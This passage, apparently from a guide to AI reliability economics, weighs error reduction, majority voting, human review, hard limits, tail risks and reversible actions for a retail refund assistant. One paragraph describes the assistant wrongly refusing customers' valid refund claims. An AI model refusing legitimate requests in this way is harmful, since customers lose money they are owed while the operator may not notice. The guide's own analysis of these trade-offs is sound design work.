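Each tenfold cut in errors prevents a tenth as much damage as the one before. Lowering the assistant's error rate from 5% to 0.5% would prevent $1.80 of damage per request. The next tenfold cut would prevent $0.18, and the one after that less than two cents.

The cost of removing each error usually rises as reliability improves, because operators remove the easy errors first. When employees review the most doubtful fifth of requests, they check 2,000 a day and find 420 errors, at about $14 per error. Reviewing the other 8,000 would uncover 80 more, at $300 per error. Voting misses the errors the model repeats, and selective review misses those it makes with confidence. Proving the improvement also costs more because, by the rule of three, a lower error rate takes more checks to demonstrate.

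Random errors are an exception, because every two runs added to a majority vote cost the same $0.10 and cut errors by a factor of six or seven. The retailer should still stop at five runs, because going to seven would cost another $0.10 and prevent only $0.04 of damage.

A fixed rule in software can also remove a whole class of errors. The payment program's limit on refunds costs the same to build whether it blocks one excessive refund a year or a thousand.

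New models can make fewer errors while taking less time or money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of a set of computer tasks in about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor completed 65.7% in about 75. On long office projects, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 at high effort outperformed Fable 5 at less than half the cost, $10.41 a task against $22.30. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* found that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index, with Astra costing about 40% as much. It may therefore make more sense to rent an expensive safeguard for a few months than to build one.

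### Damage too grave to average

Expected cost is a useful measure for the refund assistant because its errors are small and frequent, so the daily total stays close to the average. Suppose instead that one request in 10 million led to a loss of $5 million. This would add only $0.50 to the expected cost of a request, but at 10,000 requests a day, the retailer would have about a 31% chance of suffering the loss within a year. If the loss bankrupted the retailer, it could not make the money back in later years.

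The probability of a failure is also hard to know. A million test runs without a failure would show only that the rate is below about three in a million. The expected cost could then be anything up to $15 a request, and choosing between safeguards would require guessing the rate.

For harms of this kind, an operator should first set a limit on their probability, as in the assurance case described earlier, and then choose the cheapest system that meets it. Princeton University similarly treats severe failures as a reason to block a release, even when they are infrequent. Operators should treat a death or a leaked medical record the same way, because savings on other cases do not compensate the person harmed.

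The sum can also leave out harm to other people. When the assistant refuses a customer's valid refund claim, the customer loses the refund and the retailer keeps the money. A retailer that counted only its own losses would check too few refusals. Courts can shift part of the cost back to the company, as in the Air Canada case, but only when customers complain.

Making actions reversible reduces the damage from errors without making the model more accurate. Suppose half of the assistant's errors are wrong payments, and holding every refund for a day lets the retailer cancel half of those payments in time. The average damage per error falls from $40 to $30, which saves $0.50 per request if nobody reviews the decisions. The retailer would have to weigh this saving against the expense of finding the wrong payments and the delay for customers whose refunds are correct.
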